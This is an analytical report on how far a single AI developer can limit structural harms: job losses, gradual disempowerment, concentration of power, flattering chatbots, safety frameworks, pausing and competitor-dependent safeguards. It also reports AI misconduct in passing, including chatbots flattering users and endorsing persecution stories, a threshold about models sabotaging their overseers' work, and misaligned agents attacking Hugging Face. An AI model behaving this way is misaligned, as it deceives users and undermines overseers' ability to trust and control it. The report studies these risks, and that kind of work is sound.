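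Economists disagree about how much of the long decline in workers' share of income comes from weaker bargaining power, automation in general, or changes in how businesses record their income, according to International Business Times' *American Workers Are Getting The Smallest Share Of Economic Output* (2026). Even the recent growth in productivity may have causes other than AI. Gregory Daco, chief economist at the consultancy EY-Parthenon, thinks the gains so far predate AI, according to Roytburg's *Workers' share of America's income is at a record low* (2026).

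The evidence that AI reduces employment is stronger for young workers. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025) used records from the largest payroll software provider in the United States. Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the occupations most exposed to AI fell by 16% relative to less exposed ones, after accounting for changes that affected each firm as a whole. Employment of experienced workers stayed stable. The losses were mainly in occupations where AI automates work rather than helping people do it, and the result held when the researchers excluded technology firms.

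Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, did not find the same damage in a government household survey. Unemployment among recent graduates did not jump in the summer of 2026 compared with earlier summers, and it did not rise significantly relative to that of older graduates or young people without degrees. Including people who wanted a job but had stopped looking made the rate nearly two percentage points higher, but this broader rate did not rise significantly either. The Yale Budget Lab also found no clear link between AI use and employment in October, according to EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026).

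Both results could be right, because a young programmer who becomes a maths teacher disappears from the payrolls of exposed occupations without becoming unemployed. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) suggests that AI may be slowing hiring instead of raising unemployment. But if slower hiring had shut many graduates out of work altogether, Fairlie and Wu's wider count should have picked up some of them. AI has probably reduced junior hiring in some occupations, and so far most of the people affected seem to have found something else to do.

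More capable models could change that. Jason Furman, a former chair of the US president's Council of Economic Advisers, estimates that about ten people with AI could do much of the council's analytical work, according to EconoTimes.

If one developer refused to sell models for office work, employers would buy from another. A developer three months ahead of its competitors could delay the effects of its newest model by about three months. A developer could also design products that assist workers instead of replacing them, but an employer who wants to cut staff can choose a different product.

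### Gradual disempowerment and its critics

Paid work also gives people influence. The best-known account of how they could lose it comes from Kulveit and colleagues (2025), who called the process gradual disempowerment. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, and other critics of the argument describe it in roughly these steps:

1. Companies and governments serve people's interests partly because they need people. Workers can strike, and a state needs its citizens' taxes and cooperation.
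2. AI takes over more of the work, including the work of making decisions. Companies need fewer people, and the state can live on income from machines.
3. AI also produces more of what people read and watch. In the past, a culture that made its members unproductive tended to lose out to others. That pressure weakens once the economy runs without human labour.
4. The state becomes an efficient bureaucracy run by AI, with elections and consultations that decide very little.
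5. Each of these changes reinforces the others, until people have no practical way to reverse them.

No AI has to seize power for this to happen, and no company or politician has to want it.

The online essay *thoughts on gradual disempowerment* accepts much of this but disputes the outcome. People who lose their wages may still own shares, so the income from machines would go to human owners. If AI systems somehow earned money themselves, governments could tax it at more than 50%. Truthful AI advisers would also warn the leaders of the main AI companies and states, who are few enough to reach an agreement. On this view, the process leaves most people powerless and a small elite in charge, unless the AI is misaligned. The essay's rough guess is that everyone losing power to well-aligned AI is about ten times less likely than either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by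 misalignment.

Defenders of the argument reply that people can own something on paper without controlling it. Britain collects taxes in the king's name, but the king has little say over them. Share ownership also depends on a state that enforces property rights, and that state would no longer need the shareholders' labour. The royal example can also support the critics, since English kings lost their power through war and revolution rather than gradually.

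Jedlička objects that Kulveit and colleagues describe a society sliding towards catastrophe without serious opposition. The feedback loops they describe all make matters worse, but historically people have organised against technologies that threatened them. People may resist even before the threat arrives, because they act on what they expect. This is a good reason to doubt a smooth decline, but resistance could fail, or end in a conflict that leaves one side with even more power.

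The critics' main point seems right, but if only a few thousand owners and officials keep their influence, nearly everyone has still lost theirs. The concentration of power is therefore the more plausible danger, and recognizing it doesn't require settling what would happen to the elite.

A developer could also gain that power directly. In *What would actually reduce AI risk*, Todd describes how a company that is ahead could use its own models to speed up its research and extend its lead. It could do this in secret, and might end up commanding as much labour as a whole country has today. Surveillance and robotic weapons could make such power hard to remove. Todd doesn't think publishing every model would solve the problem, because that would eventually give everyone the ability to make advanced biological weapons. A single leading project would have no rival to check it and no backup if it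 went wrong.

So far, there is evidence only for the early steps. Jedlička points out that a small group of corporations controls leading AI research in the United States, with support from banks and government agencies. This shows that the industry is concentrated, but not yet that citizens have lost control of their government. The record share going to profits also fits the second step, though most of the fall in labour's share happened before AI could have caused it.

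A developer that leaves the market could make concentration slightly worse. If five companies each have a fifth of the market and one leaves, the other four would have a quarter each. The developer would do more good by staying and accepting limits on its own power, because it would still be a check on its rivals.

### Products that flatter and information that nobody trusts

Some damage to people's understanding comes from one company's product. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used software that kept users' identities private to search 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude. They looked for ones that could lead people to false beliefs, to judgements that were not really their own, or to actions against their values.

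The most common severe problem, a serious risk of distorting someone's view of reality, occurred in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. In some of these, Claude had endorsed elaborate stories of persecution. In other conversations, people asked it to write their romantic messages word for word, and some who sent them regretted it. Even a rate of one in 2,000 would mean 400,000 risky conversations a week if 800 million people each had one conversation a week. But Sharma and colleagues mostly measured the potential for harm, since they usually couldn't see what users did next.

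Users gave a thumbs-up to the worrying conversations more often than to ordinary ones, so a company that trains its models on users' ratings may be rewarding behaviour it should remove. In April 2025, OpenAI released a ChatGPT update that flattered users excessively, after giving extra weight to thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in training. It withdrew the update within days and didn't need anyone else's agreement.

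The combined effect of many products is harder to control. Suppose a town council asks for comments on a plan to clear a forest, and thousands of residents have an AI write theirs. The letters may all be honest, but because a long, fluent letter now takes little effort, the council can learn almost nothing from it about how much the sender cares. It may start to ignore all letters, including the ones people wrote themselves.

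Fakes do similar damage to news. If a reader sees 100 genuine reports and ten fakes, 91% of what they see is genuine. If cheap AI tools raise the number of fakes to 100, the genuine share drops to 50%, and a sensible reader will doubt the true reports too. Suppose five developers' tools each produce a fifth of the 90 extra fakes. If one developer blocks all the fakes made with its tool, the genuine share recovers only to 55%, and it stays at 50% if the fakers switch to another tool.

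Großmann adds that AI systems can change the values people use to judge them. If millions of people talk to assistants every day, their views about how much to leave to AI may shift, even if no single conversation contains a lie. Developers will then train the next models on those views.

*Thoughts on gradual disempowerment* counters that people who consume harmful content will visibly do worse, and that others will copy those who are doing well. This may work against an obvious addiction, but it would work less well against a false belief about vaccines or an election, because the person who holds it may never suffer for it.

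There is much less evidence for the combined effect than for the effect of single products. Anthropic can search its own conversations, but no company has the records that would show how much people have stopped believing true reports, or which developers' models contributed.

### What happened when developers tried

Developers do have some ways to limit these harms, and there is at least one real case of each.

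A developer can refuse certain government uses. In February 2026 Anthropic refused to let the US military use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The defence secretary moved to label the company a military supply-chain risk, and within hours OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon. Anthropic had lost the business to a competitor, but it is less clear whether the military gained the uses Anthropic had refused. OpenAI said its agreement ruled them out too, though critics doubted that the wording was as strict. Anthropic's refusal may have made it harder for OpenAI to leave out those limits, but outsiders can't easily check whether the military keeps to them.

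A developer can't shift harm to a rival by publishing economic data. Anthropic's Economic Index describes the tasks people use Claude for, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues used it to separate jobs that AI automates from jobs that it assists. The index didn't directly save any jobs, but it helped researchers see which workers were losing out, which governments need to know before they can design taxes or retraining. It covers only Anthropic's users, so the evidence would be much better if every developer published the same figures.

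Limits on persuasion are easier to get around. In January 2024 OpenAI suspended a start-up that had used ChatGPT to build a chatbot imitating Dean Phillips, a US presidential candidate, because OpenAI's rules banned political campaigning. The bot reportedly ran briefly without ChatGPT before the start-up took it down. OpenAI's rule and the publicity probably stopped this bot, but a more determined campaign could have carried on with an open-weight model.

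A company can also bind itself through its corporate structure or promise to share its profits. In 2019 OpenAI limited its first investors' returns to 100 times what they had put in, with anything above that going to the non-profit organisation that controlled the company. If a $1 billion stake had grown to $500 billion, the non-profit would have received $400 billion. In October 2025 OpenAI replaced the capped stakes with ordinary shares, which investors wanted before they would supply the money it needed to keep up with rivals. The non-profit kept formal control and received about a quarter of the company. It may well do better from those shares than it would have under the cap if OpenAI is only moderately successful. The cap, which was never tested, mattered most in the extreme case where one company takes a large part of the world's income.

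### Is "structural" an excuse?

Jedlička's essay contains a useful reply to companies that deny any duty to act on a harm because it is structural. It draws on the historian Alex Roland, who compares a new technology to an open door. People choose to open the door by inventing the technology, and they choose again when they walk through it by using the technology. Those who want to use it may also pay others to invent it. Employers and governments choose whether to use AI, but developers choose whether to build it, and they also advertise what it can do.

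The largest developers also influence everyone else's choices. When OpenAI released ChatGPT, its rivals hurried to release their own chatbots. A company with half the market chooses the default settings for half the users, and smaller companies may copy them. The Pentagon dispute suggests that a refusal can influence a competitor's terms even when the company that refuses loses the contract. So the test's fourth step, how rivals would respond, matters here too.

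A market-leading AI developer has the most influence where it sets the terms, such as how much its chatbot flatters users or how the military may use its model. It has less influence where customers have strong reasons of their own. For example, it can't persuade thousands of competing employers to keep paying for work they can get done more cheaply. A company may still contribute to a harm it can't prevent alone, as a factory does when it emits a small part of a city's smoke.

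Asking developers to do more creates another problem, because their own power is one of the harms. A company that decides which arguments its model may make gains influence over public debate, even if it only intends to limit persuasion. Großmann cites Ball and Hackemann's argument that the methods developers use to align models can also be used for censorship and manipulation. Todd wants the most powerful models designed so that they don't obey any single person, such as a company's chief executive. But the chief executive would have to approve that design and could later reverse it.

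A developer with good intentions still has this conflict of interest. To Anthropic's credit, Sharma and colleagues, several of whom worked there, published unflattering results about its product. But outsiders can't repeat the work without the company's data, and the company chooses what to study next. A developer should be able to propose limits on its power, but somebody else needs to decide whether those limits are enough.

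### A verdict for each harm

One developer can do little to protect jobs or labour's share of income. The leading company might delay the effect of a new model by a few months, but this would help only if governments used the time to prepare support for the workers who stand to lose. Taxes and labour law are more likely to work because they apply to every employer.

A single developer can remove only its own contribution to the risk of concentrated power, by accepting outside checks on how it uses its most capable models. If it is far enough ahead of its rivals, that contribution could be most of the immediate danger. It can do little about the slower process in which companies and states stop needing people's work.

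On shared information, a developer can prevent much of the harm its own products do to their users, and it has no good excuse for leaving that to others. It can do little about the large volume of easily produced text and fakes from all developers' tools combined.

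## Safety commitments that depend on what rivals do

Several frontier developers say in their safety frameworks which risks they think they can handle alone. Anthropic separately lists the safeguards it will keep whatever its rivals do and those it thinks every developer should adopt. Other companies have reserved the right to weaken a safeguard if a competitor lacks it.

### From a promise to pause to version 3.0

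Anthropic published the first framework of this kind, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. The company described levels of model ability and the safeguards each level would need, and promised to pause development if those safeguards weren't ready in time. Eleven other companies have since adopted similar frameworks, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, a commentary by Williams and Freund published by the research organisation GovAI.

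Anthropic's promise to pause always had an exception. In 2023 the company said it might loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer heading for global catastrophe. In 2024 it widened the exception to cover any developer that had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. In that case, Anthropic would also press the US government to act. Many people still thought the promise was binding, and Williams and Freund fault the company for not correcting them.

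Anthropic dropped the promise in February 2026, and its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) gives a collective action problem as the reason. If one developer paused to build safeguards while others continued without them, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic said this had not happened yet but was likely enough to prepare for. It also said its old policy took no account of what rivals did, but that description overlooks the exception.

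Anthropic (2026) gave two more practical reasons when it announced the new version. The first was that a single company could afford the safeguards Anthropic had introduced in May 2025 against attackers with modest resources, but the safeguards for later levels might be impossible without help from other companies and governments. The second was that it had proved hard to tell whether a model had crossed a threshold. Anthropic's models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low, but those tests didn't show that it was high. Longer laboratory studies gave ambiguous results, and more powerful models were available by the time they finished. Because the evidence was unclear, Anthropic had a weak case for asking others to act.

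Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, also defends it by arguing that the old policy created bad incentives. Reaching a higher threshold would have triggered very expensive safeguards or even a pause, so Anthropic had a reason to decide that its models had not reached one. Such a decision could have misled the public about the danger.

Williams and Freund at first disliked Anthropic's decision to drop its promise to pause, but they came to support it. They think Anthropic had three options. It could have kept the promise and paused, and so fallen behind. It could have kept the promise and used the exception, which would have tempted it to argue that its own models added little risk. Or it could drop the promise and explain why. They prefer the third option because they think an honest account of a company's limits is better than a commitment it won't follow.

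That is a good argument for candour, but Anthropic also changed what it does by default when the evidence about rivals is unclear. Under the old policy it started from strong safeguards and needed a reason to lower them, whereas now it starts from weaker ones and adopts stronger ones only if other companies do the same or it has a clear lead. Since companies rarely know much about each other's safeguards, the starting point may matter more than the conditions for changing it. Williams and Freund also point out that Anthropic could have made more promises that don't depend on rivals, such as a minimum level of spending on its safety goals.

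### Four thresholds and two lists

Anthropic had revised the policy four more times by July 2026. A table in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) lists four capability thresholds, each with the company's own plan and a more ambitious recommendation for the whole industry. In most cases, the company also says whether it expects to meet the recommendation by itself.

| Threshold | Anthropic's own plan | Recommendation for every developer | Does Anthropic expect to meet it alone? |
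|---|---|---|---|
| A model could help people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons | Maintain or improve current filters, vetting and security | Make a strong case that individuals and small teams won't become much more likely to cause a catastrophe | Yes, but without a guarantee |
| A model could replace the scarce experts needed to develop new weapons | Apply equally strong protections to more uses, and advise policymakers on early detection | Make the same case for well-funded teams, probably with security near SL4 | It doesn't say |
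| People rely heavily on a model that could sabotage their work | Publish what it knows about the model's abilities, behaviour and monitoring | Make a strong case that the model won't commit sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much more likely | Yes, but without a guarantee |
| AI could replace or dramatically speed up top research teams | Look for new kinds of security, keep logs of all critical development work, test alignment and publish the findings | Make a strong case for safety against leading states, malicious insiders and the AI itself | It expects to lead the industry, but can't guarantee safety |

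Anthropic is most confident about attacks by amateurs and about its own models' behaviour, and least confident about attacks that could come from a well-funded team or a state. This fits the earlier conclusions about misalignment and theft. But even if Anthropic fully meets the first recommendation, attackers can switch to another suitable model.

Anthropic has had the most trouble with the fourth threshold. In February, it defined the threshold as a model that could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018 to 2024 rate, into one. Under the July version, a model crosses the threshold if it meets either of two tests. The first is that models could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. The second is that AI progress has doubled its pace, plausibly because of automation, and looks set to accelerate further. Doubling is a demanding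 standard because progress compounds. If a measure of AI development normally grows ninefold each year, it would have to grow 81-fold (nine times nine) at double the pace.

Anthropic also decided in July that the second test does not count AI help that only keeps progress steady. Suppose a chip shortage would have halved the pace of progress, but AI systems make up the difference. The measured pace would stay the same, so the second test would not be met even though AI would be doing much of the work. Anthropic reasons that a steady trend gives less cause to expect a sudden acceleration. That is reasonable for predicting speed, but human researchers could still be losing their ability to check the work.

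### When Anthropic promises to match its rivals

An appendix to the policy contains three promises that depend on competitors:

- If Anthropic is in the lead, with clear evidence that nobody else will soon have a "highly capable" model, it will delay its own work until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained. The promise ends if it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
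- If there is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that case, Anthropic will match or exceed their safeguards and delay its work until it does.
- If one competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at a similar cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it, but won't necessarily delay anything.

"Highly capable" here means past the automated research threshold, so both promises to delay apply only at a very advanced stage.

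Anthropic's promises to delay also leave out the hardest case. Suppose four developers are within three months of one another, and three can show that their models are safe but the fourth can't. Anthropic's promises wouldn't apply, because no company has a clear lead and not every competitor has strong safeguards. In a race this close, one careless company is enough to free Anthropic from its promises. Anthropic says it would strongly consider a pause in cases the promises don't cover, but that leaves the decision to its managers when competition is fiercest.

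The third promise is more modest and probably more useful. It requires evidence about only one competitor and one safeguard, and it can apply today. Companies that copied each other's easy improvements would all become safer without slowing down.

### What other developers reserve the right to do

Other developers' frameworks refer to marginal risk, the extra risk a model poses beyond that of models already available. In *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, another GovAI study, Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) examined the 13 safety frameworks that organisations had published by October 2025. At least six companies took competitors' models into account in some way. Anthropic has since replaced its clause, and the other five were:

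- OpenAI could adjust its safeguards if another developer released a model with dangerous abilities and no comparable protection. It said it would do so only if this did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also announce the change and remain more protective than the other developer.
- Google DeepMind said in February 2025 that its adoption of its own safeguards might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. It removed that sentence in September, but could still relax security for a model no more capable than publicly available ones with weaker security.
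- Meta counted a model as "critical" only if a catastrophe would not happen without that particular model.
- Microsoft considered how much a model added to the abilities people could already get from other tools, including open-weight models.
- Amazon asked whether a model gave people a material advantage over existing tools and public research, which may include competitors' models.

OpenAI's clause had the clearest limits. Meta's, read literally, was the most troubling because it defined danger partly by comparison with rivals' models. If two models could enable the same attack, as in the earlier example, neither would count as critical, even though the two companies could prevent the attack together. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues say it is unclear how Meta applied the rule in practice.

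Anthropic's current policy has no list of conditions for lowering safeguards, but the company can still justify going ahead on the grounds of marginal risk, meaning that its models add little to the risk other developers already create. If the risk from the industry as a whole is high and Anthropic relies partly on this argument, its published risk report must compare its models with competitors' and explain what it has done to encourage regulation. If the argument plays a major role, the company's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps oversee the company, must both approve the report. These requirements make the argument harder to use quietly, but nobody outside Anthropic's governance has to agree with it.

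### When marginal reasoning fails

The argument for these clauses is that strict filters achieve little when attackers can switch to a model without safeguards. Williams and colleagues accept that this sounds reasonable, but they find it hard to imagine an airline persuading a regulator to relax its safety rules because a competitor had killed more passengers.

A company that wants to use the argument has to establish that the other model is as capable as its own, that the other model's safeguards are weaker, and that lowering its own safeguards would not meaningfully raise the total risk. Capability is difficult to establish even for a company's own models. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in 2025, it had not yet determined whether the model had passed the threshold for stronger protection. Comparing safeguards is harder still, because rivals keep some of them secret and testers can't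 see all of them by using the model.

The claim that a developer adds little risk by matching a rival's weaker safeguards is most plausible for misuse when attackers can already download a suitable open-weight model, as they can for ordinary fraud. It is false when harm grows with the number of users. Suppose a careless company has 10 million users and its chatbot seriously harms one in 100,000 of them each year, or 100 people. If a careful company with 90 million users drops its safeguards to the same level, another 900 people could be harmed each year. Models can also be more dangerous in combination. One might be better at finding software flaws and another at exploiting them, so a criminal with access to both could do more than with either alone.

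The argument hardly works for misalignment. A rival's badly controlled agents do not make a company's own agents less likely to break into someone's network. In the example of five developers with independent risks, each company adds its own chance of disaster, however careless the others are.

Even when each decision looks harmless, the effects can accumulate. If every new model raises the total risk by 5%, and each company considers 5% too small to matter, ten releases raise the risk by 63%, though no single release would look like the cause. Williams and colleagues also describe a sudden increase in risk, in which one company's weak safeguards lead many others to lower theirs at the same time.

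Mistakes about rivals can make this worse, even under a rule as careful as OpenAI's. Suppose two companies each block 95% of attacks and want to block slightly more than the other, but each underestimates the other's safeguards by five percentage points because it can't see them all. The first company thinks the second blocks 90% and relaxes to 91%. The second thinks the first now blocks 86% and relaxes to 87%. The first then relaxes to 83%. At each step, the company that relaxes believes it is still the more careful one, but the first now lets through 17% of attacks instead of 5%.

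Real companies would not revise their safeguards this mechanically. But the example suggests that a company should have to produce strong evidence before lowering a safeguard, and that an outside body able to inspect both models would be better placed to judge than either company.

### Slowing down

Slowing down is a harder test of these commitments than filters are, because the developer gives up some of its lead. Employees of frontier developers took up the idea of "pacing the frontier" in an open letter in July 2026, and Amodei used the phrase as the title of his September essay. He gave two reasons for slowing down. Progress had sped up sharply since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping build the next generation of AI, and the attack on Hugging Face had shown what a large group of misaligned agents could do.

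Amodei proposed three steps, which need progressively more cooperation:

1. Each frontier developer gives embedded evaluators lasting access, much like an employee's, so that they can check whether it keeps its safety commitments.
2. Developers in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of progress. Some forms of agreement are legally difficult and would need government support.
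3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, despite the difficulty of checking whether each side complies.

Anthropic committed to the first step alone. That step doesn't slow anything by itself, but it would let outsiders check any later promise to slow down.

The company went further in November. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed a law with five elements, including a speed limit on AI that improves AI. This would be a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days during which a developer could not use a significantly more capable new model to improve the abilities of future ones. A government agency could extend the period. Anthropic is trying out a shorter version on its own and will wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier.

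Anthropic has also delayed the first and largest stage of training its next model by at least six weeks. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that the company wanted the time mainly to secure the model's weights and improve its alignment. No security incident prompted the delay. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" when American frontier developers are rarely more than a few months apart.

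The delay runs from November to January (Parekh, 2026, in *AI*), so nobody can yet judge what Anthropic achieved with it. Parekh also notes that Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the day of the announcement. One morning's trading proves little, but investors did not respond to the delay by driving the price down.

### How much time the delays buy

Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers the 14-day wait absurdly short. If Anthropic loses control of its AI after six more generations of models, and nothing happens during each wait, the company will have delayed the catastrophe by 6 × 14 = 84 days. Häggström thinks six may well be too many, which would shorten the delay.

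Research doesn't stop during the wait, however, because staff can still use older models. A forecast that allows for this appears in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, in which Lifland (2026) estimates how far each measure would push back two milestones. The first is AI that fully automates AI research, and the second is AI that can do nearly all white-collar work:

| Measure | Delay to automated AI research | Delay to automated white-collar work |
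|---|---|---|
| Waiting period of 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |
| Waiting period of 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |

The figures are the middle of a very wide range. The estimate for the longer wait is also based on the generous assumption that the wait starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model.

Lifland expects the six-week training delay to postpone dangerous abilities by only two or three days, though this is probably a slight underestimate. Anthropic's researchers keep working during those six weeks, so they still make most of the progress they would have made without the delay.

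Amodei and Lifland are partly measuring different things. Six weeks can be substantial for a security team that needs protections in place before a model exists, while barely slowing the industry. The 14-day wait does more to slow progress because it applies to every new model that advances the frontier. It also gives Anthropic practice with a rule it wants made law, and may reveal problems with the rule while the stakes are lower.

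### The case for slowing down alone

A developer that slows down can make its own models safer before anyone uses them. In the earlier example, each of five developers accounted for about a fifth of the total risk, and each can reduce its own share without anyone's permission. Häggström argues that a company on course to destroy the world should take any chance to delay that outcome, whatever its competitors do.

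A developer's safety commitment may also set an example for its rivals. Amodei describes a "race to the top", in which good practices spread because they help a company compete. He asks people who choose Anthropic for a particular safety practice to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice after hearing this a few times. Amodei runs Anthropic, so he is not a neutral source. But there is some support for the claim that practices spread, since OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted safety frameworks within months of Anthropic's first one.

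A framework is a much smaller sacrifice than a delay, though, and one precedent for delay is discouraging. Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations that Anthropic held back its first version of Claude for roughly six months because it was unsure of the model's safety. The delay gave the company time to study the model, but its rivals did not wait. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and the rush to build chatbots began without Anthropic, which released Claude to the public in March 2023.

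Williams and Freund argue that a costly pause under the old policy would have credibly signaled that Anthropic took the risks seriously, and might have moved others to act. They don't expect a published report of high risk to have the same effect if the company goes ahead anyway. But a pause would be less persuasive if Anthropic could not show why it had stopped, and the ambiguous test results would make that difficult. Governments might treat the pause as a false alarm and take the next warning less seriously.

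### If the least careful company sets the pace

The main argument against slowing down alone is that other companies will overtake the one that slows. Suppose the leading developer is *L* months ahead and pauses for *P* months while its nearest rival continues at the same speed. The pause then delays the world's most advanced AI by *P* or *L* months, whichever is smaller. With a three-month lead, a six-week pause causes a six-week delay and uses up half the lead. A one-year pause causes only a three-month delay and leaves the developer nine months behind.

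So a pause shorter than the company's lead slows the industry. Once the pause outlasts the lead, the company gives up influence without causing further delay. The lead may also be very short. In the pseudonymous critique *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, CA23 (2026) expects Anthropic to have less than a month to spend on safety when it matters most.

Anthropic's claim that pausing would leave a developer unable to do safety research seems too strong. The developer could keep studying its existing models and could use open-weight models, which trail the best closed models by about three months. It would lose revenue and access to the newest abilities, which matter for some but not all research.

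A slowdown across one whole country may not be enough either. Amodei believes the right choices can make the risks very small, and Lifland takes him to mean that the United States could probably achieve this without an international agreement. Lifland disagrees because he thinks it would take many years of slower progress, and the American lead over China is much shorter than that. He wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious about negotiating. Under his plan, if China seemed determined to race, American developers would resume, but only as fast as they needed to stay ahead. Amodei rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable, because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and because he believes it can be built safely.

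### Can a belief in one's own virtue feed the race?

In autumn 2026 the writer Scott Alexander criticised people who want careful companies to stop whether or not anyone else does. He called this position SURA, for "stop unilaterally" and "raise awareness". As summarised in a reply, *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Alexander argues that a worldwide pause would be best but probably won't happen. He argues that without one, the world's chances depend on having companies at the frontier that care about alignment, and that those companies can't help if they have already left.

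Mowshowitz calls this Alexander's strongest point, but thinks moderate pressure on companies to stop could help even if no worldwide pause follows. He also thinks anyone helping build something that might kill everyone needs a very good reason to continue.

Vitalik Buterin's objection is about what happens when several groups reason the same way. *Contra Scott on SURA* (Vitalik, 2026) compares a careful company's plan to race ahead to make AI safe with a nationalist's plan to dominate the world. The plans differ greatly in tone, but both assume that "we are the good guys" and must therefore accelerate.

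The race model of Armstrong and colleagues, in which the chance of disaster rises with enmity between teams, helps explain why it is dangerous for a company to trust only itself to build powerful AI. Such a company has high enmity toward its rivals, even if its motives are generous, and will accept more risk to avoid coming second. It could make everyone safer by learning to see its rivals as tolerable winners. But if one rival really would be much worse, the fear of losing to it is reasonable, and the company can't remove it just by thinking more kindly of its competitors.

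In a reply quoted by Pace (2026) in *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race*, Alexander says his critics miss that his first choice is a mutual pause that includes governments, and his second is a pause among the most safety-minded companies. Amodei also denies that a race to the top means building safe AI faster than others can build unsafe AI, but he admits that the strategy works better for the company in front and that being in front speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz (2026) replies in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic therefore encourages its rivals to be both more careful and faster. That is a bad trade if, as he believes, even Anthropic's standards are too low. Amodei says a company can set an example without being first, though less powerfully, which weakens the case for staying in front no matter what.

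### A pause with conditions

Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, describes a more limited pause than the permanent one often assumed in the debate. One developer announces that it has stopped training more capable models, on terms that suit its own organisation. It moves the staff to alignment research and existing products, and resumes training if others do not pause in response.

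Pausing first for a few weeks avoids most of the loss in the one-year example, because the company can restart before it has used up its lead. The company also doesn't need to know what its rivals intend, since it can watch what they do during the pause. This is an advantage over Anthropic's written promises, which require strong evidence about every competitor before Anthropic will delay anything. Irving points out that companies rarely act on such ambiguous evidence.

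Rivals might promise to join a pause and then continue in secret, so the company that paused first would need embedded evaluators at the other developers or some similar check. It would also have to decide in advance what counts as joining, or its managers would feel pressure to declare the experiment a failure and restart early. Still, a developer with a three-month lead could try a six-week pause without falling behind. If nobody joined, it would lose some of its lead but learn how its rivals respond to restraint, which outsiders can now only guess.

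## Do safety documents follow tractability or severity?

A safety framework also shows which risks a company has decided to watch. Google DeepMind (2025) said its September 2025 revision aimed to address risks in proportion to their severity. A sceptic would expect companies to write mostly about the risks they find easiest to reduce. Comparing the companies' lists with an outside ranking of the dangers could test this.

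### A comparison that anyone can repeat

The comparison has four steps:

1. Choose a list of risks that the companies did not write, because their own lists can't reveal what they left out.
2. Read the current version of each framework and give every risk the strongest mark it earns. From strongest to weakest, the marks are a capability threshold, a committed safeguard without its own threshold, a mention, and nothing.
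3. Find severity ratings for the same list from people who mostly work outside the companies.
4. Look for pairs of risks with similar ratings but different marks, and ask what else differs between them.

A threshold gets the strongest mark because, unlike a passing mention of a risk, it commits the company to act when a model reaches it. In August 2026 OpenAI had early evidence that its Astra model might reach the "Critical" threshold for cyberattacks. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company responded by pausing one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks, putting its largest planned run on hold, and stopping much of its work with Astra until it had tightened security. The attack on Hugging Face was also a reason for the slowdown.

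Marking the frameworks requires some judgement. For example, a threshold for "harmful manipulation" covers people who use a model to mislead others, but not a chatbot that gives a wrong dose by mistake. It would be sensible for two readers to mark the frameworks separately and compare results.

### What 272 experts thought

The most useful ratings for this purpose come from *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026). The researchers asked 272 specialists in 37 countries to rate 24 risks over the five years to September 2030. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's ratings and reasons, and may then change their answers. Of the 272, 214 completed all three rounds, which ran from September to November 2025.

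Experts rated the severity only of risks they knew about, by dividing 100 points among five levels from negligible to catastrophic. A catastrophe meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or something comparable, such as the collapse of democracy worldwide. They did this for two scenarios. Under "business as usual", companies and governments add no new measures against AI risks. Under "pragmatic mitigations", they make cost-effective efforts to reduce them.

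These five risks had the highest mean severity under business as usual:

| Risk | Mean severity (1 to 5) | Chance of catastrophe, business as usual (95% interval) | Chance with pragmatic mitigations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% (16.9–26.4) | 12% |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% (12.0–21.6) | 7% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% (15.1–27.5) | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 3.47 | 18.0% (12.1–24.8) | 11% |
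| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% (8.9–18.1) | Between 5% and 10% |

"Dangerous capabilities" are abilities such as deception or weapons design that could cause mass harm through misuse, misalignment or accident, so this risk overlaps with weapons and cyberattacks. "Competitive dynamics" means a race in which companies or states release unsafe systems. "False information" covers errors that AI spreads unintentionally, and deliberate propaganda is listed separately.

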